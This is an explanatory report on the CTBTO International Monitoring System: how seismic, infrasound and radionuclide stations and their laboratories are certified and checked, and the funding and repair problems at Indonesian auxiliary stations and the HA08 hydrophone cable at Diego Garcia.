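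In one such test, a seismometer and amplifier for the Japanese station PS22 met the noise limit only below 6 hertz, although the required band goes up to 16 hertz. The timing of a digitizer tested at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, was accurate to 46 microseconds, more than 200 times better than the required 10 milliseconds.

### How much downtime 98% allows

Data availability is measured over a year, so a station that must deliver 98% of its data can lose about 175 hours, slightly more than a week. The station must also get 97% of its data to the IDC within five minutes of recording it, so no more than about 263 hours of data a year can be late or missing.

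The cause of an outage affects how much it counts against these limits. Every waveform station, or the national data centre that forwards its data, must be able to store at least seven days of recordings. If a satellite link fails for six days, the station can send the stored data afterwards, starting with the newest. None of those 144 hours counts as lost, although they use up more than half of the allowance for late data. If the power fails at the sensors for six days, the station has nothing to send later, and only 31 hours of its allowance for lost data remain for the rest of the year.

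The 1997 requirements treat an infrasound array as able to do its job if at least three elements are working, and Marty explains that the IDC now calculates availability from the minimum number of channels a station needs. On that basis, IS54 could lose one of its four elements without losing availability, but losing a second would reduce it. The team visited possible sites on a nearby island, so the array may eventually have more elements.

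The standard is also less strict in practice, since it will fully apply only after the treaty enters into force. Meanwhile, the Commission has used lower targets, including 90% for 2014 to 2017, which allows 876 hours of lost data a year. Auxiliary seismic stations that already existed in 1997 also needed only 90% for certification. By Marty's count, about two-thirds of the infrasound stations have met the full 98% in a typical year since 2013. Primary seismic stations averaged 87.8% in 2024, equivalent to about 45 days of missing data per station.

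### The certification procedure

The experts who set the technical requirements in 1997 left the certification procedure for later. The Secretariat wrote CTBTO's *Draft procedures for IMS station certification* (1998) and followed it with a much shorter revised version, CTBTO's *Procedures for IMS station certification* (1999). The fullest account of how this worked comes from Sandia, which helped American operators to prepare their stations. Herrington, Rembold and colleagues, in *Certification of U.S. International Monitoring System Stations*, described the process in 2000:

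1. The Secretariat forms a Certification Team for the station. The operator supplies detailed documentation, including the site survey, land leases, maps, power and wiring diagrams, equipment specifications, lists of spare parts, and plans for maintenance. It must also describe the staff and their experience.
2. The operator shows that the sensors and digitizers meet the specifications, using manufacturers' data or its own tests. The complete station then runs for several months while specialists check its data for outages, gaps and false spikes. Changing the equipment during this time can delay the evaluation.
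3. The Certification Team visits the station and asks for further tests. These can include cutting the power, restarting the system and removing the GPS signal that keeps its clocks accurate. The team also checks calibration, digital signatures and tamper detection, and whether the station stores data during a communications failure and sends them later.
4. The team sends the host a written list of problems. It separates actions required before certification from strong recommendations, requests for information and corrections to the documents. The host replies in writing, and the discussion continues until the team is satisfied.
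5. The team makes a recommendation to the Certification Group, also part of the Secretariat. If the group agrees, it certifies the station and informs everyone involved.

Sandia added a practice visit to each American station before the Certification Team's visit. Its staff ran the same kinds of tests and had the operator correct any faults. The first station to go through this process successfully was PS47 at Mina, Nevada, the array that the United States had accepted in place of a station at its test site.

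Older stations often needed rebuilding before certification. The United States built PS48 in Wyoming in 1957 to detect foreign nuclear tests. According to CTBTO's *Two new IMS stations certified in Wyoming and Western Australia*, engineers upgraded it between 1999 and 2001, and the Secretariat made its certification visit in July 2001.

### What the months of testing meant for IS54

Marty gives six months to a year as the usual test period for an infrasound station. IS54 needed about seven months. The Secretariat had an engineer at Palmer throughout the installation, who may have settled some questions normally left until the certification visit.

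The test was more demanding because it ran from the Antarctic autumn to early spring, through the April gales and the darkest weeks of winter. A solar-powered station that started in October could have run for six months in mostly good light and revealed little about its batteries. The IS54 test gave the operator and the Secretariat a full winter of data on whether half the usual power was enough.

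Australia's station at Davis, also in Antarctica, followed a similar schedule. A team worked on the installation in the summer of 2017–18, and the station received its certificate the following September, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Nuclear monitoring facility certified*. Certification can take much longer after installation. IS16 in China was complete in January 2017, and Marty expected the Secretariat to certify it by the end of 2018, but the Secretariat did not do so until 2025.

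### Who can object

The Certification Team can withhold its recommendation, the Certification Group can reject one, and the host can dispute the team's findings in its written reply. Neither Herrington and colleagues nor Marty mentions other states voting on a particular certificate or having a right to object to it. Those states take part earlier, through the Commission, which adopts the technical requirements and approves changes to a station's location.

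Leaving certification to the Secretariat keeps a technical decision out of political bargaining. If every certificate needed the approval of all signatory states, one government could try to block a station in a rival's territory. The disadvantage is that the Secretariat judges a network it is also responsible for building. At Palmer, a Secretariat engineer helped install the station that his colleagues later certified. Different people make the recommendation and the decision, which provides some protection, although both groups work for the same organization.

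A host government can prevent certification without formally objecting, because the Secretariat cannot complete its tests unless the host gives it access to the site and lets the station transmit.

The standard itself is also somewhat flexible. CTBTO's *Six more IMS stations certified* describes a certified station as one that meets all the technical specifications. Herrington and colleagues write that it must "substantially" meet them, and Marty uses the same word for some specific cases. Such flexibility makes sense where, for example, a small island has no quiet site, but it means two certified stations may perform very differently.

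IS49, on the British island of Tristan da Cunha, is certified, but Marty finds that it contributes very little to the network's ability to detect explosions. The site is windy and has no vegetation, and a shortage of suitable land made the station's noise-reduction system slightly less effective.

### What has changed since 2000

Stations still go through the same basic sequence of survey, testing and certification, but some requirements have become stricter. In 2000, operators struggled to digitally sign their data because the Secretariat had not given them detailed specifications. All infrasound stations can now sign their data. Under the current definition of data availability, the IDC should reject unsigned data, data from a site where someone has tampered with the equipment, and meaningless data such as a row of zeros.

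In 2019, however, the Secretariat was still working out the procedures for data security. Marty explains that the official availability figure was therefore not very representative of station performance, and that the IDC also calculated availability without checking the signatures. High availability by that second measure shows that data arrived, but does not confirm that they were authentic.

Calibration has also received more attention. Under the 1997 requirements, infrasound sensors had to be calibrated at least once a year. *Advancements in Quality Assurance for the Comprehensive Nuclear-test-ban Treaty International Monitoring System* describes work since 2011, with specialists outside the Secretariat, to make these measurements more reliable. The resulting system uses international standards and is meant to help stations meet the requirements for certification and revalidation, according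 to *Assurance Infrastructure of IMS Infrasound Measurements* (2019).

The manuals with the detailed rules remain drafts, because only the first Conference of member states can formally approve them. Until then, the Secretariat certifies stations under rules that the future members could still change.

The Secretariat now more often needs a facility agreement before work on a station begins, because most of the remaining stations face legal or political obstacles. Hosts used to start work before such an agreement was in force, and many still can. IS54 shows that the agreement does not always have to come first.

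### Revalidation after major changes

A certificate describes the station as the Secretariat tested it, so the station needs revalidation if new equipment or a renovation significantly changes how it responds to signals, what it can detect, or the availability or quality of its data. Revalidation uses procedures similar to those of the original certification.

Upgrading a station can be harder than building a new one because the old station has to keep sending data. The 98% requirement allows an upgrade to interrupt transmission for only a few days. Engineers may replace the elements of an array one at a time, or build a new station beside the old one and switch over after testing it. They can also install a temporary station to fill the gap.

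In 2025 the Secretariat revalidated infrasound stations at Hobart in Australia and Tsumeb in Namibia, the primary seismic station at Lahti in Finland, and auxiliary seismic stations in Jordan, Oman and Venezuela. All six had just completed renewal projects. CTBTO lists 13 projects completed that year across all technologies, and it lists ten of those facilities as revalidated the same year. The other three were air-sampling systems on Macquarie Island and Wake Island. The engineering work can therefore finish separately from the renewal of the certificate, just as it can finish before a new station is certified.

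An upgrade can improve a station without increasing the number of events it detects. At IS7 in Australia, engineers moved one element and installed more stable noise-reduction systems in 2013. The number of detections stayed about the same, but the station measured the direction of incoming sound more precisely, which helps the IDC locate the source.

Smaller changes can escape this review. Marty writes that operators sometimes replace minor equipment or alter settings without retesting all of the station's functions, and that this is one reason stations fail to resend data after an outage. Equipment also deteriorates over time. A presentation by CTBTO (2024) lists failure to meet calibration or authentication requirements among the reasons for upgrading infrasound stations. A station may therefore keep its certificate for some time after it stops meeting the standard.

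### The host's continued cooperation

Certification also does not commit a government to keep a station running. The Secretariat tests whether the station can send reliable data, and the months of operation show that the host has been willing to send them so far. A later government may disconnect the station even if it still meets every technical requirement.

No facility agreement binds the United States, so whether IS54 keeps operating depends on American policy and funding, as well as on the station's batteries. Iran had no such agreement either, and its certified seismic station near Tehran, PS21, stopped sending data.

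## Certifying air-sampling stations and the 16 laboratories

A radionuclide station has to collect a physical sample before it can measure anything, and its result reaches Vienna two or three days later. It is certified in much the same way as a waveform station, but the technical requirements are quite different, and the treaty provides laboratories to check the stations' measurements. RN49, on a plateau 460 metres above sea level in Spitsbergen, began sending data on 21 July 2002 and had its certification visit that October, according to *Climate change as observed through the IMS radionuclide station in Spitzbergen*. CTBTO's *International Monitoring System station certifications in 2003* (2008) lists it among that year's new stations.

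### How a particulate station works

CTBTO's *Provision of Sources for a Proficiency Test Exercises (PTE)* (2022) describes the daily routine at a manual station. The operator puts a fresh 46 by 57 cm polypropylene filter into the sampler, which draws air through it for 24 hours. The operator then peels off the filter's backing, presses the filter into a disc 5 cm across and about 4.5 mm thick, and puts the disc in a plastic container.

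The disc sits for up to 24 hours and then spends at least 20 hours on a germanium detector. Each radioactive substance emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the spectrum shows which substances are on the filter and how much of each there is. The station sends the spectrum directly to the IDC.

During the waiting time, natural radioactivity that would hide a weak signal decays. Radon gas from the ground decays into short-lived substances that stick to dust. One of them, lead-212, has a half-life of 10.6 hours, so only about 21% of it remains after a day. Barium-140, which nuclear fission produces, has a half-life of 12.75 days, so about 95% of it remains after a day.

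Some stations do this automatically. In one design, a robot cuts the exposed filter into 15 pieces and stacks them in a container. Another design draws air through six strips of filter at once, then stacks the strips and wraps them in plastic film.

The Commission sets these minimum requirements for particulate and noble gas equipment:

| Requirement | Particulates | Noble gases |
|---|---|---|
| Air flow | 500 m³ per hour | 0.4 m³ per hour |
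| Collection time | 24 hours | Up to 24 hours |
| Waiting time | Up to 24 hours | None specified |
| Measurement time | At least 20 hours | Up to 24 hours |
| Time until the station reports | Up to 72 hours | Up to 48 hours |
| Smallest detectable concentration | 10–30 µBq/m³ of barium-140 | 1 mBq/m³ of xenon-133 |
| Data availability | 95% | 95% |
| Maximum downtime | 7 days in a row, 15 days a year | 7 days in a row, 15 days a year |

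One becquerel (Bq) is one radioactive decay per second. A particulate station samples at least 12,000 cubic metres of air a day. If that air contains 10 microbecquerels of barium-140 per cubic metre, the whole filter holds 0.12 Bq, or about one decay every eight seconds.

Sampling more air improves sensitivity only slowly, because the filter also collects more natural radioactivity. The barium signal grows in proportion to the volume of air, V, and the random variation in the background grows with √V, so the smallest detectable concentration falls as 1/√V. With 2.5 times as much air, it should fall to about 63% of its former value. Hubbard, Wiemann and colleagues (2016), in *Filtration testing for enhanced performance of Radionuclide Monitoring Stations*, estimated about 60% from filter tests at Sandia.

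Air-sampling stations are allowed about twice as much downtime as waveform stations, which may lose a week or so a year. A failed air pump leaves a permanent gap in the record because the missed air can't be sampled later. A failed detector matters less because the operator can keep collecting filters and send them to a laboratory.

### How a noble gas system works

Noble gases pass through a filter, so a noble gas system runs the air through charcoal, which traps xenon. The system then purifies the xenon and measures its radioactivity. Ten cubic metres of air, roughly the required daily sample, contain less than one cubic centimetre of xenon.

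Some systems measure only gamma rays. Others detect an electron and a gamma ray that arrive at the same moment, which excludes most of the background. Both kinds can detect about 0.1 mBq/m³ of xenon-133, a tenth of the required 1 mBq/m³, according to *Innovative concept for a major breakthrough in atmospheric radioactive xenon detection*. *Calculation of Minimum-Detectable-Concentration Levels of Radioxenon Isotopes Using the PNNL ARSA System* (McIntyre, Bowyer and Reeder, 2006) also cites this requirement.

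Factories that make medical isotopes release xenon, as nuclear tests do, and CTBTO frequently detects their emissions. The proportions of xenon isotopes help analysts tell the sources apart, so a system must measure four isotopes separately: xenon-131m, xenon-133, xenon-133m and xenon-135. The certification rules also limit the statistical uncertainty of the isotope ratios to 15% or 20% when each isotope is present at 10 mBq/m³, according to Wernsperger, Plenteda and colleagues in *Implementation of a QA/QC programme for noble gas monitoring*.

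Traces of one sample can also contaminate the next. No more than 1% may carry over in the gas-handling equipment, and the radioactivity left in the detector from the previous measurement must stay below 5%. Without these limits, a single short release from a medical isotope factory could look like several days of emissions.

### What the laboratories do

The laboratories check what a station has found and can measure more precisely. The Secretariat expects a laboratory to detect 24 millibecquerels of barium-140 on an otherwise clean filter in a seven-day measurement. For a filter that has sampled 12,000 cubic metres of air, that is 2 µBq/m³, between a fifth and a fifteenth of the concentration a station must be able to detect, although some of the barium decays on the way to the laboratory.

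Most of the laboratories' work is routine checking. According to Nizamska, Rozmaric and colleagues in *Radionuclide IMS Network QA/QC programme*, the Secretariat typically has each certified station send one sample per quarter to a laboratory. The Secretariat picks the sample at random from the last 20 that the IDC has analysed, giving priority to any that contain man-made radioactivity.

The laboratory's result for beryllium-7 serves as the reference. Cosmic rays constantly produce this substance in the atmosphere, so every normal sample contains enough of it to measure. The Secretariat calculates the percentage difference between the two results, and also a score that takes their uncertainties into account:

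ζ = (A_station − A_lab) / √(u²_station + u²_lab)

Here A is the measured activity and u its uncertainty. A large |ζ| means that measurement uncertainty is unlikely to explain the difference. At one station, two samples from November 2023 and March 2024 gave results 18% and 19% below the laboratory's, with |ζ| slightly above 4. Nobody found a fault in the detection system. The operator had last calibrated the detector in 2022. After a new calibration with the Secretariat's help, the results agreed again.

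Of 3,700 routine samples that the laboratories analysed between 2006 and July 2025, 73% agreed with the station's result, 16% did not, and the rest were questionable. In 2023 and 2024, 87% agreed and 8% did not.

The IDC sorts samples into five levels, and Level 5 samples are the most important for the treaty. The station cuts each of these in half. One half goes to the nearest laboratory and the other to a laboratory chosen at random. The host state cannot send both halves to laboratories of its choice, but it may exclude up to 25% of the certified laboratories, currently three of the 14. A government might, for example, want to exclude the Russian laboratory because it belongs to the Ministry of Defence, or the British one because it belongs to the Atomic Weapons Establishment.

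Agreement is worse for this high-priority group, which also includes ordinary samples that stations split for practice. In 2023 and 2024, eight of 15 agreed with the station's result and five did not. Nizamska and colleagues attribute the larger differences to radioactivity being unevenly spread through the disc, so that one half may contain more than the other. This is plausible. Uneven spread would not stop a laboratory from identifying a fission product, but it makes the split sample a poor test of whether the station measured the right amount.

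### A fault that routine analysis missed

Noble gas systems need a different check because ordinary air often contains too little radioactive xenon for a useful comparison. In 2019 the Secretariat had operators inject a known mixture of xenon isotopes into their systems. The operators at each station measured the gas, then sent it to a laboratory in an archive bottle.

For one sample from Spitsbergen, the station reported 245 mBq/m³ of xenon-133 and the British laboratory reported 112. Their figures for the amount of xenon gas also differed, which helped the Secretariat trace the problem to a broken pipe in the sample storage system. Wernsperger and colleagues write that routine analysis could not have revealed the fault.

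The pipe may not have been the only fault, since a leak changes the amount of gas but not the proportions of its isotopes. The station measured a ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133 of 0.086, while the supplier's certificate gave 0.035. The laboratory measured 0.041, which is consistent with the certificate within the laboratory's uncertainty. The Secretariat therefore also recommended checking the calibration of the station's detector.

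The exercise also showed the limits of using distant laboratories. The bottles took 7.7 days on average to arrive, long enough for xenon-133 to decay to about 36% of its original amount. Xenon-135, with a half-life of 9.1 hours, fell to less than a millionth, and no laboratory could measure it.

### How a laboratory earns and keeps its certificate

A laboratory must meet ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and the Commission's own requirements. Uncertified laboratories receive a calibration sample with known contents and take part in the same annual tests as certified ones. Inoue (2017) explains in *Developments in QA/QC for IMS Radionuclide Laboratories* that this helps them prepare for certification and correct their mistakes.

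The Secretariat normally visits each certified laboratory every three years for a surveillance assessment. It has made about 70 visits in 20 years, according to *Role of the Radionuclide Laboratories in the IMS Network*, by Rozmaric, Nizamska and colleagues. The Secretariat usually lists 10 to 20 things to correct, and the laboratory takes two to six months to deal with them. In 2025 the Secretariat completed assessments of the French, South African and British laboratories.

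Between visits, the main check is the annual proficiency test. The Secretariat has run one for particulates every year since 2000, except 2020. A contractor adds a mixture of radioactive substances to clean filters and sends one to each of the 16 laboratories and one to the Secretariat. The Secretariat's specification for the tests from 2023 asks for the following:

- The mixture should contain ten to 15 main substances, with one close to the limit of what a laboratory can detect.
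- At least five should emit gamma rays in such quick succession that a detector may record two as one. The laboratory has to correct for this.
- A pair of substances, preferably zirconium-95 and niobium-95, should allow the laboratory to work out when the mixture was made.

The last task matters because the same method can date a nuclear explosion. Zirconium-95 has a half-life of 64.0 days and decays into niobium-95, which has a half-life of 35.0 days. If there was no niobium at the start, the ratio R of niobium activity to zirconium activity after t days is

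R = λ₂/(λ₂ − λ₁) × (1 − e^(−(λ₂ − λ₁)t))

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the decay rates of zirconium and niobium, each equal to ln 2 divided by the half-life. With these half-lives, t = −111 × ln(1 − 0.454R). A laboratory that measures a ratio of 0.52 can conclude that the contractor purified the zirconium about 30 days earlier.

The laboratories do not receive the certificate listing the contents. Some institutes must know what is in a radioactive parcel before they accept it, so the contractor may tell the institute but not the participating laboratory. Laboratories are scored on the amounts they measure, the uncertainties of those measurements, and any substances they miss or report wrongly.

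Over the past ten years, 95% of the laboratories' test results have been passes. But the laboratories know they are being tested and can take special care, so the pass rate may somewhat overstate their everyday performance.

A laboratory that fails a test may stop receiving station samples. The Secretariat can also require corrective action, revalidation or both when a laboratory does not meet its criteria.

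### The xenon tests of 2017 and 2018

Proficiency tests for xenon took longer to develop. *Xenon Laboratory Intercomparison Exercises Performed in 2012* (Gohla, 2013) reports that the laboratories fell into two groups. Results within each group agreed very well, but the two groups differed by about 30%, and the cause was still unknown at the time.

Gohla, Inoue and colleagues, in *Status and results of Xenon Proficiency Test Exercises*, published the results of four informal tests in 2017 and 2018. Six IMS laboratories and four others took part, and each had to meet four requirements:

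- Its result had to be within 20% of the reference value.
- Its ζ score had to be below 3.
- It could not miss an isotope that was present.
- It could not report one that was absent.

The grades ran from A to F. For an A, a laboratory also had to give a reasonable estimate of its own uncertainty.

The IMS laboratories met the 20% limit in 94% of cases and the ζ limit in 98%. None missed an isotope or reported a false one. Of their 30 grades, 29 were A or A− and one was a B. Five of the outside laboratories' 18 grades were Fs, so the test was hard enough to expose poor work.

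The laboratories measured xenon-133 in 12 samples, xenon-131m in six and xenon-133m in only one. Xenon-135 decayed too quickly to be practical. Good grades therefore do not show that the laboratories could reliably measure all four isotopes in a real sample. The Secretariat began formal xenon tests in 2021.

### Why noble gas monitoring lags behind

Only five of the 14 certified laboratories were also certified for noble gases at the end of 2025. Of the 40 planned noble gas systems, 32 were installed and 26 certified.

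The late start was mainly because, in 1996, equipment for measuring airborne xenon existed only in laboratories and was not suitable for unattended use at remote stations. CTBTO's *Noble gas detection system reaches maturity* describes 12 years of development, in which several countries built and tested their own designs. When North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, only ten systems were running, all on trial, but one at Yellowknife in northern Canada picked up xenon from the explosion two weeks later.

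The first noble gas system was certified in August 2010, at Charlottesville in Virginia, ten years after the first IMS facilities were certified. The first noble gas certificate for a laboratory went to Seibersdorf Laboratories in Austria in December 2014, according to its *Low Level Radioactivity Measurements*. Canada's laboratory received its certificate in June 2022, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada raises the bar* (2023).

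Progress in certifying noble gas systems has almost stopped, and the late start does not explain why. Gheddou and Kalinowski's *Trends in worldwide background of CTBT-relevant xenon isotopes based on IMS data* reports 25 certified systems in 2019, and there was only one more by the end of 2025. One likely reason is that the older systems now need replacing. Of the 62 recapitalization projects that CTBTO lists for 2025, 14 concerned noble gas systems.

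New designs also need long trials. *Xenon International Acceptance Testing*, by Hayes, Cooper and colleagues, describes a system that takes four samples a day, compared with one or two for older models. The system delivered 98.4% of its data in a six-month trial at the manufacturer's site in Tennessee and 95.6% in a second six-month trial at the German station RN33. The minimum was 95%, so losing about 28 more hours of data would have made it fail the second trial. The Secretariat installed five next-generation systems in 2025.

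### What depends on the station's staff

Tamper detectors and digital signatures protect a waveform station's data from the sensor onwards. But at a manual radionuclide station, the operator handles each day's filter before the detector measures it, so a digital signature on the spectrum cannot show that the disc on the detector was that day's filter.

The laboratories cannot always detect tampering either. If an operator replaced a contaminated filter with one exposed to clean air elsewhere, the replacement would also contain beryllium-7, and the laboratory would probably agree with the station's measurement. Automatic stations give operators less opportunity to swap filters. A host would also risk the wind carrying the same material to a station in another country, although the stations are on average about 2,500 km apart.

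Nizamska and colleagues report that seasonal sandstorms coincided with poor results at one station, possibly because dust made the discs uneven. They also report that stations sometimes sent the wrong sample, and that the Secretariat cancelled 46 laboratory analyses in 2023 and 2024 for reasons such as lost parcels, customs problems and a lack of postal services.

CTBTO names 14 stations for which it had to buy equipment urgently in 2025 because they had stopped working properly or were about to. Ten were radionuclide stations, which make up only a quarter of the certified network. Secretariat staff now give local operators hands-on training whenever they visit a station.

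## Paying for and repairing stations: Indonesia and Diego Garcia

A certified station needs money, spare parts and skilled staff for as long as it operates. The Commission pays to run most certified stations, while hosts pay to run their own auxiliary seismic stations. Neither source has always been enough. The European Union and Italy helped bring two Indonesian auxiliary stations back into service in 2025. At Diego Garcia, half of a hydroacoustic station was out of service for 12 years before six governments supported its repair.

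### What the Commission pays operators to do

After the Secretariat certifies a primary seismic, hydroacoustic, infrasound or radionuclide station, the Commission normally contracts its operator to run and maintain it. In August 2025, CTBTO counted such contracts for 170 of the roughly 208 certified stations and noble gas systems outside the auxiliary network. To limit costs, the Secretariat has drawn up standard operation and maintenance plans, which 141 stations now use.

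The Secretariat and the operators can monitor stations remotely and use tracking software to follow a fault until someone fixes it. In 2025 the Secretariat added a display of key operating data to the software on station computers. CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions* (2025) describes two donated programs that also help find faults early. A program from NORSAR shows how well seismic stations are working, and one from the French atomic energy commission checks data quality automatically.

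Operators have the central role in solving problems on site. If they need help, the Secretariat can send parts or staff. Manufacturers' engineers service some of the radionuclide equipment. In 2025 the Secretariat trained operators of Russian waveform stations in Dubna, near Moscow, and held a session in Vienna on auxiliary stations run in collaboration with the US Geological Survey.

For an auxiliary station, the Commission typically pays only for the computer that signs and sends the data, its backup power supply and the transmission. If the seismometer fails, the host has to pay for a new one or find a donor.

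CTBTO's list of recapitalization projects reflects this difference. Only four of the 62 projects under way or completed in 2025 were at auxiliary stations, even though auxiliary stations make up 110 of the 293 certified stations. The Secretariat gives priority to replacing parts that often fail or whose failure would stop a station for a long time. It leaves reliable parts in place beyond their planned life.

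### Facility agreements and customs

Spare parts often have to cross a border. The Secretariat handled 381 shipments in 2025 and delivered 350 of them to 63 host countries. If a primary seismic station is out of action for two weeks while a part waits to clear customs, it loses 336 hours of data, almost twice what the 98% standard allows in a year.

A facility agreement is meant to prevent such delays. It exempts the Commission from taxes and customs duties and commits the host to helping import equipment. It also settles who owns the station, how the Commission deals with the local operator, who protects the site, and what access and legal protection visiting staff receive. The CTBTO reports that stations are quicker and cheaper to repair where hosts have put these provisions into practice.

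Of the 89 host states, 50 had signed an agreement or a similar arrangement by the end of 2025, and 42 of these were in force. Those 42 states host about half of all IMS facilities, according to a paper by research fellows that CTBTO published in 2026. Côte d'Ivoire signed an agreement for its two stations in March 2026 (CTBTO 2026).

The fellows, who spoke to a CTBTO official, say some other states hesitate to sign an agreement because they fear that the sensors could reveal military movements. Others have doubts about the treaty, do not want the expense, or need a slow parliamentary process to approve an agreement. The United States is reluctant to sign one before the treaty is in force, and China also has none. The fellows suggest simpler forms, such as an exchange of letters, for states that find a full agreement difficult.

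Without an agreement, repairs can still go ahead, but the Commission may have to pay duties or negotiate exemptions case by case. Any duties come out of the same budget as maintenance, so all signatories share the cost when one host refuses an agreement.

### Indonesia's six stations

Indonesia hosts six auxiliary seismic stations, at Lembang, Jayapura, Sorong, Parapat, Kappang and Baumata, according to ANTARA News. The country's meteorological and geophysical agency, BMKG, operates them. AS40 at Lembang, in western Java, and AS41 at Jayapura, in Papua, are about 3,700 km apart.

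In 2025 the Secretariat urgently bought equipment for these two stations and others. Its staff also visited both stations, which resumed operation that year. CTBTO reports the repairs but does not say what had failed or how long the stations had been out of service. It expected further work on the other Indonesian stations in 2026.

Lack of seismological expertise is unlikely to have been the main problem. Indonesia owns 549 seismographs, according to Pandiangan (2025) in *International Monitoring System Sustainment into the future*, so the six IMS stations make up only about 1% of the instruments BMKG has to look after. The IMS stations also have to meet international requirements, such as signing their data, that may not apply to a national earthquake network.

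Indonesia signed a facility agreement on 16 April 2025 (CTBTO, 2025), and it came into force the same year. The agreement should make it easier to bring in parts. Donations from the European Union and Italy also helped to pay for maintenance and repairs that year. CTBTO's accounts do not show how much the agreement and the donations each contributed to the stations' return.

BMKG uses data from the stations in its tsunami warning system, so the Indonesian government has a reason to maintain them apart from detecting nuclear tests. That reason was evidently not enough to keep AS40 and AS41 running, perhaps because BMKG has so many other seismographs.

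### Other hosts that depend on donors

CTBTO says that the treaty's rule causes particular difficulty in developing countries whose auxiliary stations do not belong to a larger network with its own maintenance programme. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan supported such stations in 2025. The annual report gives the following results:

| Host | Station | Progress in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
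| Indonesia | AS40, AS41 | Back in operation |
| Kazakhstan | AS57 | Back in operation |
| Bangladesh | AS7 | Work to stabilize the station, new equipment |
| Senegal | AS97 | Work to stabilize the station |
| Sri Lanka | AS100 | Work to stabilize the station |
| Djibouti | AS28 | New equipment |
| Morocco | AS66 | New equipment |
| Peru | AS77 | New equipment |
| Philippines | AS80 | New equipment |

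Sundod, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *International collaboration for sustaining CTBTO International Monitoring System auxiliary seismic stations*, attribute the difficulties to ageing equipment, harsh conditions and changing technical requirements. They report that the work in Bangladesh, Indonesia and Senegal made stations more reliable and gave local operators a stronger sense of ownership. However, they work for CTBTO and give no availability figures from before and after the upgrades.

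The repairs can recover only a small part of the missing data. Auxiliary stations delivered 84.1% of their required data in 2024, a shortfall equivalent to about 17 of the 110 certified stations sending no data all year. Repairing three stations can raise the average by at most 2.7 percentage points.

### Who should pay for auxiliary stations?

In 2025 the Secretariat published a preliminary assessment of what the auxiliary stations need. It also gave the signatory states detailed options and costs for maintaining the IMS, including how to handle auxiliary stations. The annual report does not describe the options. Broadly, hosts can keep paying, donors can keep helping hosts that cannot pay, or all signatories can share the cost through the Commission's budget.

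The best argument for sharing the cost is that every signatory can use the data, but some hosts are much less able to pay than others. Donations depend on which countries donors want to help and when they have money, and may arrive only after a station has failed, as in Indonesia. A regular budget could pay for maintenance that prevents failures.

The main legal argument against the change is that the treaty's text makes hosts responsible. The 1996 resolution that created the Commission, published by CTBTO (2022), requires the Commission's funding to follow the treaty, with adjustments for the differences between the Commission and the future organization. An opposing state could argue that moving a whole category of costs from hosts to the Commission goes beyond such an adjustment.

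Cost is another objection. The change could add as many as 120 stations to the 170 stations and systems already under contract, and it would help wealthy hosts as well as poor ones. The Commission could limit support to developing countries without an established seismic network, which would be cheaper and easier to defend. But Indonesia might not qualify, since it has its own large network.

The disagreement is part of a wider dispute over how much to spend on a system whose treaty is not in force. *Navigating the CTBTO* (Mayhew and Höfter, 2024) reports that some states regard the IMS as provisional and do not think it should be fully maintained yet. Others reply that its data are already valuable and that neglecting the system now will make it much more expensive to bring up to standard later.

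The G77, a group of developing countries that includes Indonesia, stresses that the system is provisional. In its *G-77 and China Statement during the 65th Session of Working Group B* (2025), the group asked for lower maintenance costs, including the cost of operators' contracts, and for a budget that grows no faster than inflation while this is feasible. It also asked for more training for developing countries. In another statement (G77, 2025), it called on the Secretariat to keep to the existing guidelines for provisional operation and maintenance.

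Many developing hosts would save money if the Commission took over their auxiliary stations. But under the budget limit that the G77 favours, the Commission would have to cut other spending to do so. An obvious place to cut would be the primary stations, which the network relies on most to detect a test.

### A budget that does not keep up with inflation

In November 2025 the Commission froze its budget for 2026 and 2027 in cash terms, going further than the G77 had asked. Previous budgets had normally risen with inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, the 2027 budget will buy about 4% less than the 2025 budget.

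The freeze also delayed a decision on how to pay for long-term maintenance. In the *Australian National Statement to the 65th Preparatory Commission Meeting* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2025), Australia regretted the postponement and warned of growing "technical debt", meaning overdue work that someone will eventually have to pay for. It suggested using a cash surplus to fill gaps in the budget. It also singled out the primary network as the one "on which we all depend", which suggests that auxiliary stations may have to wait.

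Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam commits to a world free of nuclear testing* reported that Robert Floyd, the head of the Secretariat, warned at the same meeting that cuts could affect data quality. In its *EU Statement on the occasion of the Sixty-Fifth Session* (2025), the European Union said it expected talks on maintenance to continue early in 2026. At a later session that year, it noted that states still had to agree on an updated budget for 2027.

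Donors cannot easily make up the difference. The European Union had given the Commission more than €29.5 million in voluntary contributions by November 2025. This multi-year total equals only about a quarter of the Commission's budget for 2025, and it also paid for training and other work.

### The broken cable at Diego Garcia

HA08 is on and around Diego Garcia, in the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean. Britain is responsible for the station under the treaty, and the United States operates it. The station has two groups of three hydrophones, one north of the island and one south, each connected to the shore by its own cable. The northern cable broke in March 2014.

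Engineers located the break by sending a pulse of light along the cable's optical fibre and timing the reflection. The break was 189 km along the cable, which is about 215 km long, so it was about 26 km short of the hydrophones. The hydrophones had lost their power supply, and nobody knew whether they would work again.

No nearby station could fully replace the missing group of hydrophones because the negotiators had reduced the size of the hydroacoustic network to save money. The southern hydrophones still worked, but coverage of the northern and western Indian Ocean was incomplete until 2026.

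CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* describes how engineers restored the connection. A cable ship loaded its equipment in Singapore and sailed by way of Sri Lanka to the site, where the water is almost 2 km deep. The crew lowered a grapnel, a hooked tool that catches the cable, cuts it and holds one end. They first brought up the end leading to the hydrophones and connected it to test equipment on board. The hydrophones passed all the crew's tests after 12 years without power.

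The crew put that end back on the seabed and recovered the end nearer the shore. They joined new cable with stronger armour to it, laid the new cable across the gap and joined it to the end on the hydrophone side. Data reached the shore on 17 June 2026, and Vienna within minutes. Travel, testing and repair had taken more than a month.

### Why the repair took 12 years

The delay probably had several causes, starting with the design of hydrophone stations, whose underwater parts are built to last 20 years without maintenance. The Secretariat's policy is to run these parts until the station fails, which means it can no longer provide useful data, according to *The sustainment of the IMS Hydrophone Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT* by Haralabus, Stanley and Zampolli. HA08 had not reached that point, because its southern hydrophones were still working.

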